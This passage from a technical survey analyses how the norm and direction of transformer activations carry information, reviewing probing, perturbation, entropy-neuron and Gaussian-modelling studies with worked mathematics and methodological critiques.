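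McClendon and colleagues checked this by zeroing large coordinates at the sink one at a time. The product of gradient size and root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 whichever coordinate they zeroed. Zeroing the largest one changed the root mean square by about 5 percent. In that network, at least, the damping depends on the length of the whole vector, to which many large coordinates contribute.

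Longer training concentrates the length in fewer coordinates. McClendon and colleagues ranked the sink token's coordinates by size and measured the largest ratio between neighbours in the ranking. In Pythia-410m, an open model with published training checkpoints, this ratio rose from about 1 early in training to about 17 at the end, so a small group of coordinates had separated from the rest. Chance determines which coordinates are in the group. Three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds had no coordinate in common among their top three. One model's outlier coordinates therefore can't be used to predict those of a retrained copy.

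Researchers also disagree about whether a model needs massive activations. Vemula tested one version of the view that they are an avoidable side effect, namely that they arise because a single stream has to serve both as working memory and as the place for the final answer. If so, a second stream reserved for the answer should make them unnecessary. He built a model with this second stream and compared it with a standard pre-norm transformer at 160 and 290 million parameters, with all models at about the same loss. The outlier reappeared in the answer stream, on the same coordinate as in the working stream.

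Vemula concludes that massive activations probably serve a function, but his own baselines weaken the case. In the larger standard model, the dominant coordinate was no bigger on the start token than on the average token (a ratio of 1.01), so that model lacked the feature that the new architecture, with a ratio of 3.36, supposedly rebuilt. In a third model, normalizing the vectors that attention compares (QK-normalization) reduced the outlier's size relative to the median coordinate from 28.3 to 6.8 and the start-token ratio to 0.13, without visibly worsening perplexity. This suggests that small models, at least, can do without the extreme norm. In a new architecture, it is safer to check for the outliers than to assume that the first token is exceptional.

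### What pooling does to a CV

The arithmetic of mixing shows how one token per prompt can produce a CV of several hundred percent. Suppose a fraction p of the tokens have a norm R times that of the rest, and that the norm doesn't vary at all within either group. The pooled CV is

$$\frac{(R-1)\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{1 + p(R-1)}.$$

If one token in a hundred has a large norm and R = 16, as in the example with the coordinate of 1,000, the CV is nearly 130 percent, about what Aparin and Gaintseva report for the two 8B Llama models over all prompt tokens. With the same share of large tokens, R would have to be about 94 to reach Qwen2.5 7B's 479 percent. In both cases, the other 99 percent of tokens could have exactly the same norm. Aparin and Gaintseva's position-by-position plots fit this explanation. The CV levels off after the first few tokens, and the pooled CV falls as more ordinary tokens dilute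 the effect of the first one.

Generated tokens largely avoid the problem because they come after the prompt. In the instruction-tuned models, their average norm at a given layer hardly changes with position. The exception in the table is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has a CV of 89.6 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for the instruction-tuned version. Aparin and Gaintseva note that the base model's norms are less stable when it generates freely. A few outliers would be enough to produce such a high CV. If one token in a hundred had eleven times the usual norm, the CV would already be 90 percent.

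Pooling layers inflates the CV in the same way, because the stream's norm grows with depth. If the norm were identical for all tokens at each layer but climbed evenly from 1 to 10 across the network, the pooled CV would be about 47 percent. Guda avoids this by computing a CV for each layer and then averaging, but the average hides differences between layers. In Dalili and colleagues' data for Llama 3.1 8B, the CV ranges from 1.7 percent in one of the later layers to 13.4 percent in one of the first three.

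Typical norms can differ between kinds of text even at the same position and layer. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports the mean norm of responses in many languages at layer 32 of Qwen3-32B. The mean ranges from 123.2 for Greek to 183.8 for Chinese and tends to be higher for languages with a larger share of web text. The norms in an equal mixture of Greek and Chinese responses would have a CV of at least about 20 percent, even if the norm never varied within either language.

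## How much information the direction carries, and how much the norm

An activation is the product of its norm and its direction, and the direction is often said to carry the information. Guda bases this claim on the thin shell, reasoning that if norms at a layer barely vary, whatever distinguishes one input from another must lie in the direction. Aparin and Gaintseva find the same assumption behind steering methods that rotate activations without changing their norm.

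The claim can be interpreted in at least three ways, and evidence for one interpretation doesn't establish the others. It can be about what information the next layer can get from an activation, what an outside observer can decode from it, or which changes to it alter the model's output. For example, an observer could decode something about the text from the norm even if no layer uses it, and changing the norm could affect the output even when nothing about the text can be decoded from it.

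### What the next layer can read

In a pre-norm model, a block can't read the norm of h directly, because the normalization cancels any positive factor a:

$$F(N(a\,h)) = F(N(h)).$$

An attention block also uses other tokens' activations, but it receives normalized copies of those too. Multiplying each token's raw activation by a different positive number would therefore not change the block's outputs. In a post-norm model, the block takes h itself as input, so rescaling h between blocks would change what the block computes.

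The norm can still reach the next layer indirectly. Suppose that one raw coordinate has the value 10 in every vector, in a model with d = 4,096 and RMSNorm. Before the gain, the normalized value of that coordinate is 640/‖h‖, which is 10.7 when the norm is 60 and 9.1 when it is 70. The next layer can then recover the norm from that coordinate alone. This is compatible with the equation above, because multiplying h by a would also multiply the constant coordinate. Direction and norm therefore need not be independent, since the direction determines the norm if some part of the vector is constant. A massive activation is poorly suited to conveying the norm this way, because a coordinate that makes up nearly all of the norm has a normalized value close to √d regardless of the other coordinates.

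### The norm as an inverse step size

The norm does matter when the block adds its output to the raw stream, which turns a·h into a·h + F(N(h)). Take the vector h = (3, 1, −1, 1) from the earlier example and a block output f = (0, 1, 1, 0), perpendicular to h. Adding f turns h by 22.2 degrees. If the stream holds 3h instead, the block adds the same f, which turns the stream by only 7.7 degrees. For a perpendicular output, the tangent of the angle is ‖f‖/(a‖h‖), so small turns are roughly inversely proportional to the norm.

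If the stream h is multiplied by a and a block then adds f, the result is a·h + f = a(h + f/a). The next normalization cancels the outer factor, so the next block receives the same input as if f/a had been added to the original stream. The same step can be repeated up to the final normalization. With epsilon at zero, multiplying the stream by a at one layer therefore has exactly the same effect on the model's predictions as dividing the output of every later block by a, so the norm acts like the inverse of a step size.

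When a is very large, the later blocks have little effect, and the model predicts roughly what its final normalization and output matrix would produce directly from h. As a approaches zero, the next block's output overwrites the stream. A start token whose norm is sixteen times that of its neighbours is closer to the first case, because a block would need to write a vector sixteen times as long to change its direction as much as theirs.

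The scale stops mattering altogether only after the last block, because nothing more is added to the stream and the final normalization removes the factor a before the model computes its scores. At any earlier point, the raw norm helps determine how much of the existing content survives.

### Equal norms in attention

A fixed norm also affects which tokens attention can select. Each attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from every token it can attend to, then scores each key by its dot product with the query. Brody and colleagues showed that when all keys have equal norms, every key can receive the highest score from some query. When the norms differ, some keys may not receive the highest score from any query.

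When all keys have the same norm R, a key used as the query scores higher with itself than with any key in a different direction. Its score with itself is R², while its score with a key at an angle θ to it is R² cos θ.

The keys (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) have unequal norms. The third is the midpoint of the first two, so its score for any query is the average of theirs and cannot exceed both. Similarly, any key that is a weighted average of other keys can never score higher than all of them. RMSNorm without a gain rescales the three keys to (√2, 0), (0, √2) and (1, 1), all of length √2. The query (1, 1) then gives the third key a score of 2 and the others about 1.41.

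In a real model, each head computes its keys by multiplying the scaled activations by a learned matrix. If the matrix is invertible and no gain is zero, the query can compensate for the matrix and the gains, and can still select any distinct normalized vector. But a head usually compresses thousands of coordinates to about a hundred, and after the compression one key can again be an average of others, so normalization doesn't guarantee that a particular head can select a given token.

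### What a probe can decode

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. Aparin and Gaintseva trained separate probes on the raw activation h, its direction h/‖h‖, and its norm ‖h‖ in seven models. They used four datasets, with labels for truthful answers (TruthfulQA), toxic comments (CivilComments) and positive film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB). The table shows their published accuracies, averaged over the seven models.

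| Dataset | Raw activation | Direction only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| CivilComments | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |
| IMDB | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |

Removing the norm changed the probe's accuracy by at most 0.9 points across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and in ten of them the probe did slightly better without it. Probes on the norm alone scored between 45.2 and 57.9 percent, which Aparin and Gaintseva describe as near chance.

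In the Llama and Qwen models, activations at the last prompt token already have similar norms, so dividing by the norm hardly changes them. The close match between the first two columns is therefore limited evidence that the probes don't need the norm. Gemma 2 9B is a better test because its norms vary far more. Removing the norm lowered probe scores by at most 0.9 points in that model too, although its probes were the weakest of the seven on every dataset, scoring 58 to 75 percent on raw activations.

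The norm-only column is the more direct evidence, though it compares a probe that uses one number with a probe that uses thousands. A linear probe on one number can also only set a threshold, so it would miss a label that goes with both very short and very long vectors. Still, these results make it unlikely that the norm carries much information about sentiment or toxicity. On TruthfulQA, the norm-only probe scored above 50 percent for all seven models, which may be a faint signal.

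The norm carries more information about other properties, such as a token's part of speech. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) trained probes to recognize part of speech in Pythia-410M, where guessing would be right 16.7 percent of the time. Accuracy was 29.7 percent from the norm alone, 81.6 percent from the direction and 82.3 percent from the full vector. In their layer-by-layer results, the norm-only probe reached 39.9 percent at layer 4 but stayed below 20 percent from layer 8 to layer 20.

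In those layer-by-layer results, the probe averages 91.6 percent accuracy on the full vector and 79.9 percent on the direction alone, a gap of nearly 12 points that does not appear in the headline comparison. The probe's settings could explain the gap. The coordinates of a 1,024-dimensional unit vector are typically about 1/32 in size, and a probe that penalizes large weights has trouble with such small inputs. Rescaling all the unit vectors by the same constant would show whether the missing accuracy came from the norm.

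### Disturbing the norm and the direction by the same distance

Decoding leaves open whether the model depends on what the probe finds, so several researchers have disturbed activations and watched the output. A fair comparison needs a common measure of size, because stretching a vector by half and turning it by one degree are very different interventions. Vardhan and Teja fixed the Euclidean distance δ between the original and the disturbed vector. To change the norm, they multiplied h by 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖, chosen at random. To change the direction, they turned h towards a random perpendicular direction by the angle θ for which

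$$2\,\|h\|\,\sin(\theta/2) = \delta.$$

If a vector has norm 20, moving it a distance of 5 along its own direction multiplies its norm by 0.75 or 1.25, while moving it the same straight-line distance at constant norm turns it by 14.4 degrees.

Their main model was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and uses LayerNorm. They disturbed the raw activations of all tokens at each layer from 8 to 15, where norms typically lie between 15 and 25, and repeated everything with five random seeds. They measured the loss (the average error in predicting the next token) on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. They also measured accuracy on 200 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model is correct on a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Without disturbance, the loss was 4.107 and the accuracy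 was 89.5 percent.

| δ | Loss increase, norm | Loss increase, direction | Accuracy drop, norm | Accuracy drop, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | | |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | | |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 36.0 points | 22.1 points |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | | |

Vardhan and Teja report that, at the smallest displacement, rotation raised the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. The step-size argument predicts such a difference. A slight rescaling leaves the next block's output unchanged and only shifts the balance between old and new content, whereas a rotation immediately gives the next block a wrong input.

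The ratio falls to 2.2 at δ = 10, but there the rotated model predicts worse than uniform guessing. Its loss is 11.2, while assigning equal probability to each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. The rows for δ = 1 and 2 are therefore the useful ones for comparing direction with norm.

The agreement test gave the opposite result. At δ = 5, rescaling reduced accuracy by 20.4 points and rotation by only 1.6, even though rotation raised the loss more than five times as much. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and norm have partly separate functions, and that the norm helps encode a word's position in the sentence's grammatical structure. As evidence, they report that the norm correlates with a word's depth in the parse tree, and that rescaling reduces this correlation from 0.142 to 0.036, while rotation reduces it only to 0.126. But a correlation of 0.142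 accounts for about 2 percent of the variance, so it does little to explain a 20-point drop in accuracy.

A simpler explanation is that the disturbances accumulate. Eight layers in a row each change the norm by 5, up or down at random. For a vector of norm 20, four more reductions than increases would shrink it to zero, apart from what the blocks add in the meantime. The paper's measurements are consistent with this. By layer 15, the rescaled vectors were on average 12.7 away from their undisturbed counterparts, more than half of a typical norm. When a vector has shrunk to almost nothing, the next block's output dominates it, so its direction changes as well. At δ = 15 and 20, a single reduction can reverse a short vector, although the paper states that δ stays below the norm in all experiments.

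Because the disturbances accumulate, the distances are also matched only at the first disturbed layer. By layer 15, the rotated vectors were 35.9 away from their counterparts, nearly three times as far as the rescaled ones. The agreement test compares two sentences, so its outcome depends on whether both receive the same random draw. A shared disturbance would largely cancel, while separate draws would add noise to the comparison. Disturbing a single layer, with the same draw for both sentences, would test the agreement effect more cleanly.

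### Where the damage from a norm change comes from

Vardhan and Teja also tried to find where the damage occurs by restoring parts of the computation. They stored the outputs of every LayerNorm in layers 8 to 15 during an undisturbed run and inserted them into a disturbed run at δ = 5. This recovered 29.9 percent of the loss increase from rescaling and 13.7 percent of the increase from rotation. Inserting the stored attention outputs instead recovered 15.2 percent for rescaling and 28.4 percent for rotation. They interpret this as two pathways, with the norm acting mainly through LayerNorm and the direction mainly through attention.

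The structure of a pre-norm block suggests a simpler interpretation of the LayerNorm repair. If the blocks in layers 8 to 15 receive undisturbed inputs, they also produce undisturbed outputs. The remaining 70 percent of the damage from rescaling must then come from the step-size effect, in which the raw stream reaches layer 16 with its older contributions weighted wrongly against the newer ones. The paper suggests that the feed-forward blocks may account for much of the remainder, but the repair covered the inputs of those blocks too.

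The loss result also holds in some other models. At δ = 2, the ratio of rotation damage to rescaling damage was 23.2 in Pythia-410M, 56.8 in Pythia-1.4B and 32.7 in OPT-1.3B, all of which use LayerNorm. But in OPT, the attention repair recovered more of the rescaling damage than of the rotation damage, the opposite of what it did in Pythia.

In TinyLlama-1.1B, the only RMSNorm model in the study, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization is responsible, but this seems doubtful because RMSNorm cancels a positive factor just as LayerNorm does. A fixed δ is also a different share of the norm in every model. Reducing the norm by 2 removes 80% of the length of a vector of norm 2.5, but only 10% for a vector of norm 20. If TinyLlama's activations are short in the disturbed layers, this alone might reverse the result. Expressing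 δ as a fraction of each vector's norm would show whether it does, and whether the higher ratio in Pythia-1.4B is also related to scale.

### Scrambling against halving

Guda compared direction and norm in ten instruction-tuned models of up to 120 billion parameters. He set aside from each raw activation the direction of the predicted token and at most 28 directions along which his prompts differed most. The remainder, which he calls F, still spans thousands of dimensions. One intervention shuffled the coordinates of F and flipped their signs at random, which preserves its length but destroys its direction. The other halved the length of F without changing its direction. He applied each intervention about an eighth of the way through the network and had the models answer 84 prompts in several languages and styles, including program code.

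After the scrambling, 6.1 percent of the answers were identical to the undisturbed ones, compared with 38.8 percent after the halving. Scrambling left fewer answers unchanged than halving did in all ten models. It changed the first token in 64.8 percent of cases, compared with 12.4 percent for halving. Guda also measured the change in the predicted next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. The divergence was 2.846 after scrambling and 0.047 after halving, a sixtyfold difference.

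He takes this as support for direction over magnitude, but the two interventions differ greatly in size. Random signs make the scrambled F nearly perpendicular to the original, which moves it by about 1.41 times its length, while halving moves it by 0.5 times its length. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the difference in distance alone would make the divergence from scrambling about eight times that from halving. A rotation of about 29 degrees would move F as far as halving does, whereas scrambling rotates it by about 90. The changes here may be too large for the square rule to hold, so dividing by eight would not reliably correct for the difference in size.

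Halving F also turns the whole activation towards the directions set aside, because F shrinks and they do not. If F holds 90 percent of the squared norm, the turn is about 15 degrees. The experiment shows that these models tolerate a large loss of length in most of the vector much better than a complete loss of its direction, but it doesn't establish how direction and norm compare at equal distances.

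The scrambled models remained surprisingly coherent. Guda classified 74 percent of their answers as minor reframings and only 2.5 percent as breakdowns. Later layers can therefore often produce a sensible answer, though seldom the same one, even after an early activation has lost most of its direction. When he repeated the experiment about 70 percent of the way through the network, scrambling was again the more disruptive intervention in every model.

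### Large rotations from ordinary typing errors

We can learn little from random rotations about how activations turn in normal use. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added typos to 100 prompts, of the kind a user makes by hitting a neighbouring key, and chose ones that left the number of tokens unchanged. They compared the activations with and without the typo in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the mistyped token, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its norm stayed about the same.

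The result supports the view that differences between inputs show up in direction. It also shows that direction reflects much besides meaning. A typo produces a different token, and the activation reflects that even when any reader would understand the word. The effect fades quickly along the text. In Llama, the rotation about ten tokens after the typo was below 15 percent of its value at the typo.

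David and colleagues compare these angles with the average angle between unrelated prompts, 34.6 degrees, but the two are not directly comparable. The baseline was measured in Llama at the last token of the user's turn. This end-of-turn token is the same in every prompt, so its activations share a component that keeps the angles between them small, whereas the typo comparison replaces one token with another.

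A turn of 43 to 56 degrees moves a vector by 0.73 to 0.94 times its norm. That is roughly three times as far as the displacement of 5 that multiplied Pythia-410M's perplexity by more than 40. Yet the models usually still interpreted the request correctly. In a separate check with heavier typing errors, a language model used as a judge rated the intent as preserved in 94.6 percent of 594 pairs of answers.

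Several differences could explain why the typo did less harm despite causing a larger turn. A typo affects one token, while Vardhan and Teja disturbed all tokens at eight layers. They also rotated activations in random directions, which a model isn't trained to handle, whereas typos occur in training text, so the model has been trained on similar activations. The angle alone therefore doesn't predict the damage, and the number of tokens turned and the direction they turn in can matter more.

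### Neurons that act through the final normalization

The experiments so far change the norm from outside. Trained models also change it themselves, and in at least one case the change has an identifiable function. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a small group of neurons in the last feed-forward block. A neuron here is one hidden unit of the block, and it adds a fixed vector, its output weights, to the stream in proportion to its activation. These neurons have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on which token the model favours. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons because changing their activation changes the entropy of the output, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible tokens.

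The mechanism depends on the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final normalized vector into one score (logit) per token. Suppose that this matrix maps some direction to zero, and that a neuron adds a vector v in that direction, perpendicular to the rest of the stream h. The neuron adds nothing to the scores directly. But the final normalization now divides by a larger number, so every score shrinks by the same factor:

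$$\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + \|v\|^2}}.$$

If v is three quarters as long as h, the factor is 0.8. Suppose only two tokens have non-negligible probability and their scores differ by 4. When the neuron acts, the difference falls to 3.2, and the probability of the higher-scoring token falls from 98.2 to 96.1 percent. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident.

This is consistent with the final normalization removing scale. Multiplying the whole vector by a constant would change nothing, but the neuron lengthens only a part that does not affect the unembedding's output. Since the normalized vector has a fixed length, that part takes up more of it and the part that does affect the output shrinks. The neuron therefore changes only the direction of the normalized activation.

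Stolfo and colleagues found such a set of ignored directions in GPT-2 Small. Its unembedding maps 768 dimensions to scores for 50,257 tokens and could use every dimension, but about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the scores. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. Their weights are large, and weight decay should have shrunk them if they served no purpose, so the arrangement is probably useful to the model.

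To test the mechanism, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the final LayerNorm free to recompute its scale and once with the scale frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the scale made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the scale frozen, in some cases only a small fraction of the full effect. The entropy neurons thus act largely through the denominator of the normalization, and a method that attributes predictions to neurons by their direct effect on the scores would miss most of their effect.

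They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, the last of which uses RMSNorm. When a passage starts to repeat, language models become very confident that it will continue as before, and they incur a large loss if it doesn't. The entropy neurons seem to help by lowering confidence in this situation. More generally, neurons that lower confidence increase the loss when the model is right and reduce it when the model is wrong, as one would expect.

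*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides a strong test of this account, using versions of GPT-2 adapted through continued training to work without normalization. These versions still had the neurons in question, with the same characteristic weights. Disabling the top three changed the loss considerably in the original GPT-2 Small and Medium, but hardly at all in the versions without normalization, where the neurons had no denominator to act on.

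Entropy neurons may do more than set the overall confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that disabling them more often changes whether a model answers from the text in its prompt or from what it memorized in training than disabling random neurons does. Rescaling all scores by one positive factor can't change which token ranks first. So if the most likely next token changes, either the neurons' small direct effects change the order of tokens with close scores, or something other than the common factor affects the scores, such as a LayerNorm bias, whose contribution isn't rescaled.

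*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares entropy neurons before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It finds largely the same neurons, with very similar weights, and concludes that they can't explain why the model's confidence differs after post-training. That doesn't follow, because the comparison leaves out how strongly the neurons activate. A neuron with unchanged weights still increases the residual stream's norm more if post-training makes it activate more strongly.

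## What a fixed norm does to Gaussian models of activations

Many methods treat the activations at a layer as samples from a Gaussian distribution, which is easy to fit because a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ determine it completely. Its density is

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)\Big).$$

Under this formula, every weighted sum of the coordinates is Gaussian, the components along the principal axes of Σ are independent, and every region of the space has nonzero probability. Normalized activations completely violate the last condition, even though a histogram of any one coordinate may look Gaussian.

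### Zero volume and a singular covariance

Before the gain, normalized activations lie on a sphere of radius √d. The sphere's surface has no volume, so a Gaussian with any μ and any invertible Σ gives it probability zero, even though the activations always lie on it. Epsilon gives the surface only a negligible thickness in a large model. The gain and bias turn the sphere into a shifted ellipsoid, whose surface also has no volume.

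A second problem with LayerNorm is that Σ has no inverse. The coordinates of a normalized activation y always sum to zero, so the variance along $\mathbf{1}$ is zero and the density above doesn't exist. The gain multiplies each coordinate by γᵢ, which changes the null direction from $\mathbf{1}$ to the vector g with coordinates 1/γᵢ. For the gain (2, 1, 1, 1), g is (½, 1, 1, 1). The bias doesn't change the null direction, because adding a constant vector leaves the covariance the same. If some γᵢ is zero, g is undefined, but coordinate i is constant, so its axis is a null direction.

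RMSNorm does not force the variance to be zero in any direction. A uniform distribution on its sphere, for example, has mean zero and identity covariance. The fixed norm constrains the first two moments only by requiring tr Σ + ‖μ‖² = d. A covariance estimated from a sample can still be singular, because n vectors span at most n − 1 directions around their mean. With Guda's 40 prompts, for example, the estimated covariance for an 8B Llama model has rank at most 39 in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

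A common remedy for a singular covariance Σ is to add a small constant λ to its diagonal. With LayerNorm, this makes the density depend heavily on λ for vectors off the hyperplane. If λ = 0.001, a step of 0.1 along the null direction adds 0.01/0.001 = 10 to the quadratic form in the exponent, while the same step along a direction of variance 1 adds about 0.01. It is safer to drop the null direction and fit the Gaussian in the remaining d − 1 dimensions, which gives a proper density, although the sphere still has zero volume in that space.

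### Why the histograms look Gaussian

Suppose a normalized activation is uniformly distributed on the sphere of radius √d. The density of any one coordinate t is then proportional to

$$\Big(1 - \frac{t^2}{d}\Big)^{(d-3)/2},$$

which approaches $e^{-t^2/2}$ as d grows. Excess kurtosis measures how far the tails differ from a Gaussian's. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3, and it equals zero for a Gaussian. For this coordinate, the fourth moment is 3d/(d + 2) and the variance is 1, so the excess kurtosis is −6/(d + 2), or about −0.0015 for d = 4,096.

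Such a difference would be too small to see in any realistic histogram. An estimate of excess kurtosis from n Gaussian values has a standard error of about √(24/n), so it would take 11 million independent activations to make the error as small as the deviation.

The same holds for several coordinates at once. The Poincaré–Maxwell–Borel lemma states that, for any fixed k, the first k coordinates of a uniform point on this sphere approach k independent standard Gaussians as d grows. Diaconis and Freedman (1987) gave an explicit bound in *A dozen de Finetti-style results in search of a theory*. For k up to d − 4, the variation distance between the two distributions is at most

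$$\frac{2(k+3)}{d-k-3}.$$

The two distributions' probabilities for any event differ by at most this amount. With d = 4,096, the bound is 0.002 for one coordinate, 0.006 for ten, 0.05 for a hundred and 0.65 for a thousand. For all 4,096 coordinates, the probabilities can differ by 1, because the fixed-norm vector always has a norm of 64 and a Gaussian vector has exactly that norm with probability zero.

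Real activations are not uniform in direction, so the lemma doesn't apply to them directly. But bell-shaped histograms also arise from distributions very different from a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a sphere. If each coordinate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the vectors occupy only the corners of a cube. Their projection onto a direction that weights all coordinates equally has an excess kurtosis of −2/d, which is close to zero when d is large, because the projection averages many independent terms. Bell-shaped histograms along a few directions therefore don't establish that the activations are jointly Gaussian.

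Testing the norms of normalized activations can show that they are not Gaussian with far fewer samples than testing a single coordinate, which would take millions. The norm of a sample from a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions is typically about 64, but it has only about a 1 percent chance of landing within 0.01 of 64. The chance that three independent samples all do so is about one in a million, so three normalized activations with norms that close to 64 are already strong evidence against the Gaussian.

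For activations with unequal variances, the test works best after whitening, which subtracts the mean and rescales the principal axes so that every direction has variance 1. If the activations are Gaussian, the squared length of the whitened vector has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The mean and covariance should come from separate data, because whitening n ≤ d vectors in general position with their own mean and covariance (using the pseudoinverse, which ignores null directions) gives every vector length exactly (n − 1)/√n, whatever distribution they came from.

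### Heavy tails from the norm alone

Raw activations usually err in the opposite direction, because their norms vary more than a Gaussian allows. Let h = r·u, where u is a uniformly random unit vector and the norm r is independent of it. Since the fourth moment of a coordinate of u is 3/(d(d + 2)) and its variance is 1/d, the kurtosis of a coordinate of h (without subtracting 3) is

$$3\cdot\frac{d}{d+2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[r^4]}{\mathbb{E}[r^2]^2}.$$

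If r is constant, the last factor is 1 and the kurtosis equals the sphere's value. Any variation in r raises both. For a small coefficient of variation (CV) c, the excess kurtosis is roughly 12c². If the norms are normally distributed with a CV of 30 percent, the exact formula gives an excess kurtosis of 0.95. A skewed distribution with the same CV can give somewhat more. Variation in the norm alone can therefore make activations look heavy-tailed along every direction.

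Variation in the norm affects the frequency of extreme values far more than it affects the kurtosis. A Gaussian coordinate exceeds six standard deviations about once in a billion samples. If the norm has a CV of 30 percent, a coordinate does so about five times in a million, which is some 5,000 times as often. A CV of 8 percent makes such values about twelve times as frequent, although it raises the excess kurtosis only to 0.08. Aparin and Gaintseva's measurements of Llama models show that a CV of 8 percent is typical of the last prompt token. A fixed norm changes the tails much less. At six standard deviations, the density of a coordinate of the sphere is 6 percent below the Gaussian density for d = 4,096 and 43 percent below it for d = 512.

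Pooling tokens can produce much heavier tails. If one token in a hundred has a norm sixteen times that of the others, the formula gives a kurtosis of about 156, even when directions are uniform. Dividing each vector by its norm before computing the kurtosis tests whether differences in norm cause the heavy tails. If they do, the excess kurtosis should fall to about zero.

Variation in r also makes the coordinates dependent. They remain uncorrelated, but a large magnitude in one coordinate suggests that r is large, which makes large magnitudes in the others more likely. On a sphere the effect is reversed, because the squared coordinates have a fixed sum, so a large magnitude in one makes large magnitudes in the others less likely. A method that treats uncorrelated coordinates as independent is wrong in both cases.

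### Heavy tails that residual connections preserve

Heavy tails also have sources other than variation in the norm. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) trace them to the residual connection, which adds a block's output to the stream. They focus on the practical consequences for quantization, which stores numbers with few bits. A quantizer that covers a wide range to include a few outliers has little precision left for ordinary values.

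The argument rests on how kurtosis behaves under addition. If independent variables xᵢ have equal variance and excess kurtosis γₓ, the weighted sum Σ wᵢxᵢ has an excess kurtosis of

$$\gamma_x\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}.$$

With d equal weights, the excess kurtosis of the weighted sum is γₓ/d. A block without a residual connection replaces each coordinate with such a sum of all the others, which averages out the heavy tails. A residual connection keeps the old coordinate in the sum at full weight. If the block's output is Gaussian, independent of the stream and has ρ times its variance, the excess kurtosis only falls to γₓ/(1 + ρ)². This is a quarter of the original value when the variances are equal, and 91 percent when the output has 5 percent of the stream's variance.

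This explains how heavy tails survive from layer to layer, but not how they grow. Under these assumptions, the sum never has a higher excess kurtosis than the stream did, so training has to create the outliers. Ji and colleagues write that residual mixing can also amplify non-Gaussianity, but that would require a dependence between the stream and the block's output that their lemma excludes.

The models were Llama-style, with 24 layers, 768 dimensions and RMSNorm, and were trained on about 13 billion tokens. After training with AdamW, a standard optimizer, the model with residual connections had an excess kurtosis of 73,998 at layer 8, 40,527 at layer 16 and 553 at layer 22. A version without residual connections reached only 0.259 at layer 16. It needed an orthogonal initialization and KL Shampoo, an optimizer meant to keep the weight matrices close to orthogonal. With KL Shampoo, the residual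 model's kurtosis grew more slowly but remained high.

A kurtosis of 73,998 suggests that a few very large values dominate. If a fraction p of all values are equally large outliers, the kurtosis can't exceed about 1/p, so at most about one value in 74,000 can be an outlier. A sequence in this experiment has 512 tokens with 768 coordinates each, so if the figure covers all the values in the layer, there are at most about five outliers per sequence. A few massive activations on attention-sink tokens would produce this pattern. Measuring the kurtosis again without those tokens would show whether residual connections make the remaining activations heavy-tailed too.

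RMSNorm without its gain limits the magnitude of every coordinate to √d and fixes the mean square at 1, so the average fourth power can't exceed d, which is 768 in this model. The much larger figures must come from raw activations, or from activations after a very uneven gain.

The residual-free model's 0.259 is close to zero, but it describes only single coordinates, so the activations may still not be jointly Gaussian. By the 12c² rule, a norm CV of about 15 percent would produce this value. The benefit for quantization is clearer. With 8-bit weights and 6-bit activations, the residual-free model averaged 41.4 percent accuracy on eight question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 34.8 percent for the residual model trained with the same optimizer. At full precision, the residual model scored higher, 45.2 percent to 43.5 percent. Ji and colleagues trained each model only once,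 and the residual-free model completed 1.7 training steps per second, compared with 4.8 for the residual model with AdamW.

### Distributions that respect the norm

Several established distributions can replace the Gaussian. The suitable choice depends on whether the norm is fixed and, if so, how it was fixed.

For unit vectors, the simplest choice with a preferred direction is the von Mises–Fisher distribution. It has a mean direction m and a concentration κ, and its density on the sphere is

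$$p(u) = C_d(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\, m^\top u}, \qquad C_d(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa^{d/2-1}}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\, I_{d/2-1}(\kappa)},$$

where I is the modified Bessel function of the first kind. At κ = 0 the distribution is uniform, and a larger κ concentrates it around m.

A Gaussian with equal variance in all directions leads to this formula when one keeps only its samples of norm R. Write such a sample as Ru. For a mean μ and covariance σ²I, the exponent is

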